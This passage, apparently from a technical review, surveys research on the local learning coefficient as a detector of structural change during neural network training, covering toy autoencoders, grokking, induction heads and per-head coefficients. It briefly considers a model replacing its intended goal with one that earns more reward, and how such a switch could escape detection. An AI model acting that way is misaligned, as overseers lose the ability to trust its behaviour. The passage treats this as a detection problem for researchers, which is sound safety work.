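The toy autoencoder also let Chen and colleagues compare training with the Bayesian posterior. The hexagon has a loss 0.0206 lower than the pentagon's and a λ 1.5 higher. Given these differences, the free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 samples. They then added a constant for the prior, which penalizes the hexagon's longer arrows, and predicted 601. When they sampled the posterior directly, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 samples. The theory worked well here, but the constant raised the prediction by about a third, and nobody knows such constants for a large network.

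The gradient descent runs used 1,000 samples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon, but none moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. The posterior can therefore jump from one solution to another without a matching change during training, perhaps because the two solutions are far apart or a region of high loss separates them.

Chen and colleagues proposed that the reverse does hold. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also jumps between those two solutions at some number of samples. Since training lowers the loss, the main requirement is that the LLC rises. The LLC rose in every transition they saw, and their free energy calculations supported a matching posterior jump for all but two. For those two, the jump would occur at a very small sample size, where the free energy formula is unreliable.

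The hypothesis made precise the 2023 agenda's conjecture that rapid changes during training reflect jumps in the posterior. It is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers went on to measure the LLC in transformers, which doesn't require assuming that the posterior jumps. Later toy networks also complicated the view that training moves from simple solutions to complex ones, because in some of them the LLC falls as the network improves.

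### Attention heads that learn to sort

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The network receives the unsorted list and a separator, then outputs the sorted list one number at a time. It has two attention heads and no feed-forward layer, so one product of its weight matrices shows which numbers a head attends to, and another shows how attending to a number changes the output. To sort, the network attends to the smallest number larger than the current one and copies it.

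Training went through three stages:

1. In roughly the first hundred steps the network learned to sort. The loss fell steeply and the LLC rose.
2. Both heads then copied overlapping ranges of numbers, while the loss and LLC stayed nearly flat.
3. The heads divided the numbers between them, so that each copied only its own ranges. The loss fell a little further, and this time the LLC fell too.

In the third stage, a network that can already sort reorganizes, so accuracy is of little use for detecting the change. The loss improves, but that doesn't identify the kind of improvement. The drop in the LLC indicates that the new arrangement is simpler, in the sense that it constrains the parameters less. The drop also coincides with the reorganization. In a version with three heads, the first signs of the division appeared when the LLC was at its peak, and the overlap shrank as the LLC fell.

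The LLC still dropped when Urdshals and Urdshals removed weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, so the drop did not depend on that rule. It happened between about steps 2,000 and 10,000, while the heads specialized. The rank of the weight products, a simpler measure of complexity designed for this architecture, did not drop in that run. In another variant, without layer normalization (a step that rescales activations), the rank collapsed while the network was only 20% accurate, and the LLC fell later, when the heads divided the numbers among themselves. The LLC therefore tracked the heads' specialization better than the rank did.

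This fall in the LLC is a problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If a new solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ, the free energy formula favours it at every sample size, so the posterior never jumps to it as the sample grows, unless the constant terms cause a jump. If the estimates are right about the direction of change, gradient descent passed through the overlapping arrangement because it was easier to reach, not because a smaller data set would have favoured it.

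The training data determined which arrangement the two heads learned. When the numbers in each list were closer together, one head's share of the number range shrank until it switched to copy suppression, lowering the scores of the numbers it attended to, while the other head copied the whole range. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly, so its role was to make correct answers more confident. The LLC was considerably lower in this arrangement. Further training on different data could turn the divided arrangement into copy suppression but not the reverse. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that this is because a more degenerate solution is harder to leave.

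The LLC also did not reflect some changes. In the three-head network, one head switched to copy suppression around step 5,900. The switch did not show up in the loss on the training distribution, the LLC or the rank, but the loss on lists with closer numbers fell. In a network trained on numbers up to 200, one head began contributing across the whole range, which looked like a qualitatively different solution, and again the LLC did not drop. Conversely, the LLC dropped slightly in a network with a single head, which cannot divide the numbers between heads.

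The three-head case matters most for detecting goals, because a switch between equally rewarded goals would also leave the training loss unchanged. Researchers found the change in this case by inspecting the weights and testing on different lists. The LLC would not have signaled that there was a change to look for.

The sampler settings may have contributed to the misses. Urdshals and Urdshals looked for settings around which the estimate was stable. They used an nβ of about 82 for most networks, but step sizes ranged from 0.000001 to 0.001 and the number of draws per walk from 2,000 to 200,000. The network with the larger range of numbers had the largest step size and the fewest draws. However, the three-head network had 60,000 draws per walk, and its switch still did not show.

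### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones until much later in training, when it starts to generalize. The usual task is addition modulo a prime such as 53, which gives 2,809 pairs of numbers, and the network typically trains on 40% of them. Grokking is a harder test for the LLC than the other two settings because the usual measures of training performance barely change when the network starts to generalize.

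*Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) reports early estimates of the LLC for this task, made at a hackathon in October 2023. A commenter on the post could not tell from the LLC curve where generalization began, and thought the curve's rise might only reflect the falling training loss.

In the most thorough answer so far, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (March 2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units from 100 random starting points. They computed the LLC on the training data alone, with nβ = 30, γ = 5, a step size of 0.0001, and three walks of 600 draws after 100 discarded ones. The LLC rose to a peak before validation accuracy (accuracy on the held-out pairs) jumped, then declined as the network generalized. Training accuracy had been saturated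 for a long time by then, so falling training loss cannot explain the decline.

The LLC therefore moved before accuracy changed. It did not clearly move before the validation loss, whose curve it closely mirrored, so anyone with held-out data could have watched the validation loss instead. The LLC is more useful where no held-out data exist, as with a goal nobody has thought to test for. Even then, a peak can be recognized only after the curve has turned down, and Cullen and colleagues did not test how often an LLC peak would give a false alarm.

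The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all parameters, takes less compute than the LLC and did almost as well. The two rose and fell together until grokking was over. After that, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace rose. Cullen and colleagues think that the network was still simplifying while the directions that mattered grew sharper. If so, the LLC measured something that curvature does not, but only after grokking, which is the event a detector is supposed to catch.

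The early peak may also depend on the network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that in a different small network learning the same task, the LLC rose at first and then declined smoothly, with no distinct change when the network generalized. A count of the network's internal features did drop sharply at that point. The count came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, few of which are active at once. The two measures had a correlation of 0.908, but any two quantities that mostly fall during training will correlate strongly, even if their sharpest drops come at different times.

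### What the theory failed to predict

Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a low LLC, and they derive formulas for both. For the generalizing solution, their formula predicts λ = K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden units and p is the prime. The estimates grew in proportion to K and to p, which supports the theory.

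The formulas do not, however, predict the measured fall in λ, which would require the generalizing solution to have the lower value. With K = 1,024 and p = 53, the generalizing solution should have a λ of about 80,900, while the formula for memorization gives at most about 27,100. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the memorization formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out most of the ways that layer could constrain the loss. The generalizing value would also be lower if many hidden units were redundant, but the network would have to behave as if it had fewer than 344 distinct units for the order to reverse. The theory is therefore compatible with the measured fall, but the derivation doesn't yet explain it.

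Cullen and colleagues do not rely on the absolute size of their estimates, and other toy results suggest they are right not to. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated the LLC of linear networks, for which the true value follows a known curve. The estimates followed a curve of the same shape, but with coefficients about 13% too small. Estimates for polynomials were also below the theoretical value. This may be because high powers of small numbers are tiny, so the random walk can change their coefficients almost freely. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials can coincide when inputs are restricted to an interval such as −1 to 1, but different polynomials never coincide on a whole interval.

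Lakkapragada's main aim was to predict how long grokking takes. The proposed law comes from chemistry, with F for free energy:

time to generalize ∝ exp( β_eff × (F before − F after) )

Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The estimates used a step size of 0.003, γ = 5 and 500 steps. The logarithm of the waiting time tended to fall as the difference in free energy increased, with a lot of scatter. Lakkapragada counts this as weak support, but the formula as written predicts an upward slope if β_eff is positive, so there is a sign inconsistency somewhere.

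A second test used 60 copies of the toy autoencoder. The slope was positive, but it became negative when Lakkapragada located the transitions with a cruder method. Lakkapragada judged this test inconclusive.

There is good reason to expect such a law to fail, because the time a chemical reaction takes depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, and their difference in energy doesn't determine that height. LLC measurements from before and after a transition can't be used to infer anything about the barrier, and Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as an open problem.

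## Training stages in a three-million-parameter language model

Experiments on toy networks don't settle whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) marks new structure in a model that learns from ordinary text. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by estimating the LLC throughout the training of a small language model. Like large language models, this one develops in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. The title of an earlier version of the study had "drives" between degeneracy and development. The published title has "and" instead, and the researchers call their evidence for a link suggestive.

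### The two networks and their stage boundaries

The language model is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each, no feed-forward blocks and about 3.4 million parameters. It was trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so words are often split into pieces, such as "te" and "ll" for "tell". Earlier researchers had studied this architecture closely and found induction heads in it, so Hoogland and colleagues could check the LLC against those findings.

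They also trained a network of about 50,000 parameters to do linear regression from examples. Each sequence has a hidden task t, a list of four random numbers. The network sees pairs of an input x (four more numbers) and an output y, where

y = t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + t₃x₃ + t₄x₄ + noise

and must predict the output for the next input. The task changes with every sequence, so the network can predict well only by working out the task from the examples.

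To find the stages, the researchers smooth the LLC curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and draw a boundary wherever the slope is zero or very close to it. Each network has two turning points, where the LLC switches between rising and falling, and two pauses within a rise or fall. The boundaries at turning points are more secure because the slope has to pass through zero there. At a pause, the slope may never reach zero, so whether the pause counts as a boundary depends on a threshold. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and the amount of smoothing, but once researchers have fixed these choices, a program can find the stages without human judgment.

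Smoothing uses checkpoints on both sides of a boundary, so anyone monitoring a live run would recognize the boundary only after training had passed it, as with the LLC peak in grokking.

### From word pairs to induction heads

The LLC curve of the language model has five stages.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
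| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing identified |

To check what the model learned in stage LM1, the researchers compared its predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The mismatch was smallest around step 900, at only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. At that point the model was predicting mostly from the current token.

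In LM2 the model began to use more of the text. Ablating the positional embedding, the parameters that encode where in the text a token stands, made almost no difference to the loss before step 900, but afterwards the ablated model's loss was increasingly higher than the original's. The model also became much better at completing common sequences, such as the tokens that make up "Python", than at predicting text in general. It could hardly have learned such sequences earlier, because they depend on the order of the tokens.

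In-context learning arrived with the induction circuit, which needs heads in both layers. For example, the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer adds to "urs" the information that "D" came just before it. When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer uses that information to attend to "urs" and raise its probability as the next token. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the preceding token during LM3 and LM4. During LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend to where a repeated token had first appeared, which the researchers measured on sequences of mostly random tokens. The model's loss on the 500th token of a text also fell relative to its loss on the 50th, so it was making better use of earlier tokens.

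LM3 and LM4 together run from about 0.7 to 1.7 billion tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for the models in which Olsson and colleagues first studied this change. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads form very early in training in models of any size with at least two layers, but that it is unclear when and why they form. Developers therefore can't look up when even the best-studied structure will appear in a new model.

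Timing can also add to the evidence from ablation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that removing an induction head from a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that point, but not that it gained in-context learning because the circuit formed. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that induction no longer required two layers. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Hoogland and colleagues made no comparable intervention on degeneracy, so their evidence for a link between the LLC and the induction circuit is only that the two coincide in time.

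The heads that would later form the circuit had already begun to connect during LM2. The second-layer heads were reading from the same directions in the network's activations that the first-layer heads write to, before any measurable change in the outputs or attention patterns. This supports Mikhail Samin's suspicion that a network may build an algorithm before the algorithm has much effect. The LLC was rising steeply throughout LM2 for other reasons, so its curve did not show this early connection separately. The curve's turn at step 6,500 did come before the induction heads formed. Someone who recognized the turn within 2,000 steps would have known that something was changing, but not what it was.

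LM5 lasts two-thirds of the training run. The loss fell almost as much as in LM4, so the model was still learning, but Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in its structure or behaviour. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which studies the same model using susceptibilities, still describes the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

### Changes that the loss hides

The language model's loss falls in every stage, and none of the boundaries between stages is obvious in the loss curve. In LM3 the LLC, an estimate of the model's complexity, also falls, even as the model becomes more accurate. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that interactions between attention heads cause this, but they did not find the mechanism.

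The researchers saw something similar in a one-layer language model, whose LLC dropped between steps 400 and 900. That model began to use positions and learn common sequences at step 900, as the two-layer model did. But the LLC curve has an additional boundary before step 900, and the researchers did not investigate what it meant.

The regression network has larger and clearer falls in the LLC.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
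|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21 | The network learns to predict about zero every time |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and weights begin to vanish |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44 | Weights vanish in more parts of the network |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +4 | Nothing identified |

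A network that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero, since positive and negative outputs are equally likely. The network then acquires in-context learning in LR2. Both changes are visible in the loss.

Over the next 280,000 steps, the loss improves by only 0.12, while the LLC falls by a third of its earlier gain. Many of the weights that rescale activations in the final normalization layer go to zero, so the network's output comes to depend on a handful of directions. Parameters that affect the output only through those weights stop mattering. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in the LLC, but their argument holds only for weights of exactly zero, and they can't rule out other causes. They trained the network without weight decay or any other explicit pressure toward small weights.

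During the same period, the network became worse at learning from inputs with more than about three times the usual variance, although it kept improving on typical ones. This change is the most relevant in the study to detecting goals, because it affects behaviour outside the training distribution and barely shows in the training loss. The LLC fell during this change, but it did not reveal a change of this kind in the three-headed list-sorting network. However, the regression network lost a skill and did not adopt a different goal. The researchers also had to test many input sizes to find out which inputs were affected, because a fall in the LLC does not identify them.

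Other changes in the regression network happened within a single stage. Early in LR2, predictions improved near the start of each sequence but worsened near the end. The network's ability to refine its answer with later examples stabilized only around step 23,000. The LLC rose throughout without a plateau, so counting stages understates how many separate things a network learned.

Simpler measures of curvature did worse than the LLC. The trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalue revealed only one of the regression network's four boundaries. The curvature fell from about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and rose from around step 120,000, while the LLC kept falling. The trace had been almost as informative as the LLC in the grokking experiments, so the LLC's advantage depends on the network.

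### Other runs and other sampler settings

Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds, which changed the initial parameters and the order of the data. All five regression networks went through LR1 to LR5. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 split into further stages. The estimates are noisy late in training, so the researchers draw no conclusions from these extra boundaries. The agreement across seeds is good evidence that the early stages are not accidents of one run, but the five runs of each experiment shared the same architecture and data.

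Repeating the estimates matters most for the small changes. When the researchers repeated the regression estimates with different sampling noise, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training, more than the entire rise in LR5. To limit the problem, they used the same sequence of noise and batches at every checkpoint, so that errors tend to affect neighbouring checkpoints alike. This made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape.

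The estimates hardly changed with the batch size used in sampling, or with the size of the data set once it was large enough. The temperature, step size and localization strength needed careful tuning, which the researchers did on final checkpoints. They then checked the settings on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can make the random walk diverge near the beginning. A developer monitoring a run in progress has no final checkpoint to tune on.

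For the two-layer language model, nβ was 21.7 and the localization strength γ was 100. With localization this strong, the formula for a quadratic valley shows that a direction with loss w² adds only 0.15 to the estimate, although its true λ is 1/2. If the valley becomes ten times steeper, with loss 10w², the contribution rises to 0.41 while λ stays at 1/2. Some of the rise in the language model's LLC could therefore come from valleys that became sharper without any loss of degeneracy. The regression network had weaker localization and a larger nβ, so the same w² direction adds 0.45, which is much closer to 1/2.

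Estimating the LLC at all of the language model's checkpoints took about 200 GPU hours, compared with 6 for training the model. For the additional runs, the researchers used fewer random walks, which reduced the compute for estimation to roughly that for training. They expect that the number of sampling steps per checkpoint will not grow with model size, in which case estimation would take much less compute relative to training in a long run.

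### Estimates at checkpoints that are not minima

The theory requires a checkpoint to be at a local minimum, and almost none of these are. Hoogland and colleagues find it surprising that the estimator works far from a minimum, since one would expect the random walk to slide downhill there, and they leave the explanation as an open problem. One possibility they suggest is that the estimator measures the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current checkpoint is at a critical point.

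A short calculation shows what a slope can do to the estimate. Suppose the loss falls in one direction with a constant slope s. The walk drifts downhill until the spring stops it, at an average distance of nβs/γ from the checkpoint. The loss there is lower by nβs²/γ, and the estimator multiplies that by nβ, so

change in the estimate = −(nβ)² s² / γ

With the language model's settings, this is −4.7s². A slope of 0.58 would lower the estimate by 1.6, enough to account for the whole fall in LM3. LM3 appears in every run, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the loss could become steeper at the same point each time. Measuring the slope at those checkpoints would help show whether it explains the fall. The falls in LR3 and LR4 are harder to explain this way, because the loss was almost level by then.

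### A general solution that gives way

Structure that a network learns may not last. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained larger regression networks, with 2.65 million parameters, on a fixed collection of M tasks. Two solutions predict well in this setting. The general solution, ridge regression, allows for any task and works on new ones. The specialized solution averages over only the M training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. It always has the lowest possible training loss, but it does worse than ridge regression on tasks outside the collection.

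With very few tasks, the networks went straight to the specialized solution. With 362 or more, they approached the general solution and stayed close to it. With 16 to 128 tasks, they approached the general solution and then moved away from it. For example, the network trained on 64 tasks performed best on new tasks at step 9,200 of 150,000, then became steadily more specialized.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. They assume that the general solution has a higher loss but a lower LLC, so the formula favors it only early in training. The LLCs of the finished networks fit this account reasonably well. For networks that specialized, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and passed the general solution's LLC at about the number of tasks where the general solution became temporary. It levelled off above 32 tasks, which the researchers had not expected. Some of the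 random walks for networks with few tasks had not settled, so those values are less certain.

The formula also predicts that the model should eventually adopt the specialized solution for any finite number of tasks, but above the threshold it never did. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible explanations, without reaching a conclusion: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility late in training, and differences between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

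For detection, the LLC during training matters more than its final value. In some networks it spiked around the step when performance on new tasks began to decline, as a useful detector should. In networks with more tasks, the spike was weaker or absent. These networks switched solutions near or during a fall in the LLC that occurred in every network, probably because weights were vanishing as in LR3 and LR4. The new solution may have been adding complexity while the rest of the network lost it, leaving little or no spike in the total LLC.

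An evaluator who tested the 64-task network at step 9,200 would have correctly concluded that it could handle new tasks, but the finished network could not. Similarly, if a model first acquires the intended goal and later replaces it with one that earns slightly more reward, detecting the first goal gives false reassurance. A detector therefore has to keep tracking a structure after it appears. Since the LLC does not reliably mark the replacement, developers would also have to repeat behavioural tests at regular intervals, including on inputs unlike the training data.

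### If nobody had known about induction heads

Hoogland and colleagues knew what they might find because earlier researchers had described induction heads and previous-token heads, and had shown that simpler transformers learn word-pair statistics. The LLC curve alone would have given them four boundaries, the direction and size of each change, and a set of checkpoints to compare.

The researchers also compared the model's predictions before and after each stage, token by token, which requires no theory of what the model has learned. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model became better over stages LM3 and LM4 at predicting the pieces of "Dursley" when the name had appeared earlier in the text. A researcher who noticed this might have guessed that the model had learned to copy repeated names, looked for the heads responsible, and discovered induction.

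LM5 is a fairer test because nobody had a hypothesis ready for it, and the search found nothing there. The fall in LM3 and the extra boundary in the one-layer model are also unexplained. All the changes the researchers identified in the language model were of kinds they knew to measure from earlier work. The matches between boundaries and measured changes would be more convincing if they were closer than matches with randomly placed boundaries, since a researcher who tracks enough measurements will find some that change near any given step.

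One would also expect this order of stages without singular learning theory, because a model needs positions before it can learn sequences, and it needs previous-token heads before induction heads are useful. The order is therefore little evidence for the theory behind the LLC, though this doesn't make the LLC a worse detector.

Induction was easy to detect because names and phrases recur in almost every long text. Hoogland and colleagues expect only such "macroscopic" changes to produce plateaus in the LLC of a whole model. The rare-token self-knowledge considered earlier would lower the loss by 0.0001 nats, one four-thousandth of LM4's effect. It could form in the middle of LM5 without creating a stage boundary.

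## Learning coefficients of single attention heads

A stage boundary in a whole model's local learning coefficient (LLC) does not show which part of the model changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) narrows the measurement by varying only one component's parameters, computing the loss on a chosen kind of text, or both. The paper tests these refined LLCs on the three-million-parameter language model whose five training stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped.

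### Weight refinement and data refinement

Split the checkpoint's parameters into those of one attention head, h₀, and all the rest, r₀. The weight-refined LLC freezes the rest:

λ̂(head) = nβ × (average of L(r₀, h) − L(r₀, h₀))

The average covers only nearby settings h of the head's parameters, so the result estimates how tightly the loss constrains them when the rest of the network is fixed at its current values.

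The data-refined LLC lets every parameter vary but replaces the training loss L with L′, the loss on another data set, such as computer code:

λ̂(data) = nβ × (average of L′(w) − L′(w₀))

It estimates how tightly prediction of that kind of text constrains the whole network. Combining the two gives

λ̂(head, data) = nβ × (average of L′(r₀, h) − L′(r₀, h₀))

where the settings of h come from the local posterior

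p(h) ∝ exp( −nβ L′(r₀, h) − (γ/2) ‖h − h₀‖² )

This estimates how much information the head holds about the chosen text. The random walk is the same as before, except that it draws batches from that text and drops the part of each step that would move a frozen parameter.

A head's refined LLC is not its share of the model's complexity, because the refined LLCs of a model's components do not add up to the LLC of the whole. For example, if the loss is (u + v)², freezing v makes the loss quadratic in u, so u has a coefficient of 1/2, and v has the same. The two together also have a coefficient of 1/2, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

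### Sixteen heads grouped by their curves

Wang and colleagues used a method that doesn't use the LLC to find out what each of the model's 16 heads does. For each head, they replaced the output with its average, collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and used a program to match those tokens to known patterns. They also inspected the tokens by hand.

| Layer | Role | Heads | What they do |
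|---|---|---|---|
| First | Previous-token | 2 | Attend to the token just before |
| First | Current-token | 1 | Attends to the current token, for reasons not fully understood |
| First | Multigram | 5 | Help predict common sequences |
| Second | Induction | 2 | Continue repeated sequences |
| Second | Multigram | 6 | Help predict common sequences, including matching brackets |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, that may have gaps, such as "prevent ... from". The category of multigram heads is partly a catch-all, since it includes every head without one of the other roles.

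The heads' weight-refined curves start out similar and diverge gradually over training, with no single moment of separation. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with four clustering algorithms and chose the number of groups by eye. With three groups in the first layer, two of the algorithms reproduced the three roles exactly. The other two put the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads instead. With two groups in the second layer, three of the four algorithms separated the induction heads from the rest. Random groups of the same sizes would match the roles with probability 1/168 in the first layer and 1/28 in the second. The agreement is unlikely to be luck, but it is somewhat weaker evidence than those odds alone would be, because the choice of algorithm and number of groups was free.

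Three more training runs provide a better test because the researchers reused the groups fitted to the first run. In the second layer, the groups picked out exactly the induction heads in all three runs. In the first layer, with three groups, the match was exact in only one run.

The clustering used complete curves, on both general text and code. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads without seeing how the curves developed, so someone monitoring an unfinished run would have less information. The curves could show that two heads resembled each other, but the researchers needed ablation and attention patterns to identify them as induction heads.

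Multigram heads that had memorized more distinct sequences tended to have higher final learning coefficients, with an r² of 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second. Heads that follow a short rule, such as induction, had low coefficients. If this holds in larger models, the coefficient could help distinguish a memorized list of facts from a general procedure. However, the correlations come from only a handful of heads per layer.

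Plain ablation scores, tracked over training, separate many of the same heads and take less compute. The LLC distinguished the current-token head and one induction head more clearly, while ablation was better at revealing a first-layer head that spent much of training attending to spaces. The Hessian trace did worse than either method. It was noisy, grouped one induction head with the multigram heads, and gave no clear result on code. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland said he thought other techniques could also cluster the heads.

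### Two induction heads that differ on code

Code repeats variable names and syntax, and it contains few of the sequences common in English prose. Wang and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that induction heads would have higher coefficients on code than on general text, and that multigram heads would have lower ones.

They also found a difference between the two induction heads that they had not predicted. At the end of training, the heads had nearly identical coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code, which suggested that it had specialized in patterns typical of code. When the researchers ablated each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without the other.

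The code-specialized head also formed several thousand steps later, judging by when its coefficient on code peaked. To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated one induction head at a time and measured how much the model still gained from earlier text. The gain from the remaining head appeared at about the time its coefficient peaked. The whole-model curve had shown a single stage, LM4, in which "induction heads form".

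Refinement can also show an evaluator changes that cancel out in the whole-model LLC. In all five of Hoogland and colleagues' runs, the whole-model LLC fell in the way that defines stage LM3. In some of the additional runs it never did, but the coefficients of the multigram heads still began to fall after LM2.

The method also worked on one larger model, Pythia-70M, a public language model with 70 million parameters. The difference between a head's coefficients on code and on general text identified the only previous-token head in one layer and, with one exception, the induction heads in the next layer.

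### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues' most striking result was a circuit nobody had described before. They found it after noticing that the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until around LM3. They reasoned that if heads in different layers then start to work in combination on more complex sequences, the heads might lose some of what they had learned about simple ones.

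To measure knowledge of simple sequences, they used a trained one-layer model as the source of the data. The loss became

L′(w) = average of KL( one-layer prediction ‖ two-layer prediction )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A head's coefficient under this loss reflects how much it contributes to predictions that a one-layer model can also make.

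During LM3, this coefficient began to fall in the first-layer multigram heads but kept rising in the second-layer ones, where it began to fall only in LM5 and by much less. The coefficient also fell in the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which their changing roles can explain. The fall in the first-layer multigram heads was surprising, since ablation had indicated that they worked on multigrams throughout training.

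The researchers then looked for what had changed:

1. They compared ablations at step 8,500 with ablations at the end. One first-layer head had at first helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end, removing it damaged bracket matching, as removing a certain second-layer head did. The phrase "years ago" had moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer one.
2. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to the second-layer bracket head. On made-up sentences with a quotation inside parentheses, the model became worse at closing the quotation, starting at about the expected time. On sentences with simple parentheses, the same intervention did harm during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training.
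3. They measured composition scores, which show how strongly one head reads from the directions another writes to. During LM4, the scores between the multigram heads of the two layers rose together.

Wang and colleagues call this cooperation the multigram circuit. The evidence is good for the bracket head, because cutting its input from the first layer worsened the predictions that should depend on that input. The evidence is weaker for the other multigram heads, because a composition score does not show that any prediction depends on the connection. Hoogland told Filan that the team still did not fully understand the model.

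The refined LLC gave the researchers a reason to look at those heads, and ablation then confirmed the change. Comparing the ablations at the two checkpoints could have revealed the change without the LLC. Even so, the LLC's usefulness in choosing which heads to examine is more encouraging for detecting unknown structure than the match between clusters and known roles.

### Where the coefficient of one head misleads

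Some functions are spread across many heads. Suppose that ten heads each supply a tenth of a signal, with one relevant parameter per head, so that the loss is the square of the average of the ten parameters. The true coefficient is 1/2 for each parameter alone and for all ten together, but the estimates depend on how the signal is spread. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, an nβ of 30 and a localization strength γ of 200, the estimate would be 0.115 if one head supplied the whole signal, with loss w². With the signal spread over ten heads, the estimate is 0.0015 for each head, about 77 times smaller, and 0.015 for all ten jointly. Such a function could easily be lost in the noise of every single-head curve as it forms.

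The remedy is to let the whole group vary together. Wang and colleagues did this for the two induction heads, and their joint coefficient on code peaked when the model's main improvement in in-context learning ended. But they already knew which heads to combine. Without that knowledge, there are many groups to consider, since sixteen heads form 120 pairs and 560 groups of three, and large models have far more heads. Anthropic's researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, treat how much heads in a layer share functions as an open question. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a redundant group of eight heads in a one-billion-parameter model. Measuring those heads separately did not track their joint importance.

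Backup heads are even harder to measure. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads that contribute little to a prediction until researchers ablate the heads that normally make it, and then partly replace them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect compensation for many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B. A backup head that is idle on the measured text hardly affects the loss, so its coefficient is a poor measure of what it could do. It can also lower the main head's coefficient, because it still responds to its inputs while its parameters are frozen during the main head's random walk, and can compensate for some of the damage. Ablating a single head underestimates its importance for the same reason, so agreement between the two methods would not rule out the error. If researchers know which head is the main one, they could ablate it first and then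 measure the others.

A head's coefficient can change even when its own parameters don't. Suppose a head's parameter w affects the output only through a later parameter d, and the loss is d²w². When d is zero, w has no effect and its coefficient is 0. Once a later layer starts to use the head, d is nonzero and the coefficient is 1/2. Further changes in the size of d affect only the estimate, not the true coefficient. With Wang and colleagues' settings, raising d² from 1 to 10 raises the estimate from 0.115 to 0.375. This problem also arises in practice. Ji and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the change in a related curvature measure to a component's own weights.

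Such a change may still matter for detection, since a head that later layers have begun to use has become more important. It is misleading only if researchers conclude that the head itself learned something. Researchers could also wrongly conclude from a falling coefficient that the model has lost a function. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) finds, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, that different heads may carry out the same algorithm at different times in training. Researchers therefore have to follow the function from head to head, as in the "years ago" example.

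The estimates also add some uncertainty. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) found that the learning coefficient curve estimated for a single head depends on the sampling algorithm and its step size, and that the standard sampler can give plausible but inaccurate results without an obvious warning.

### The data set as a hypothesis

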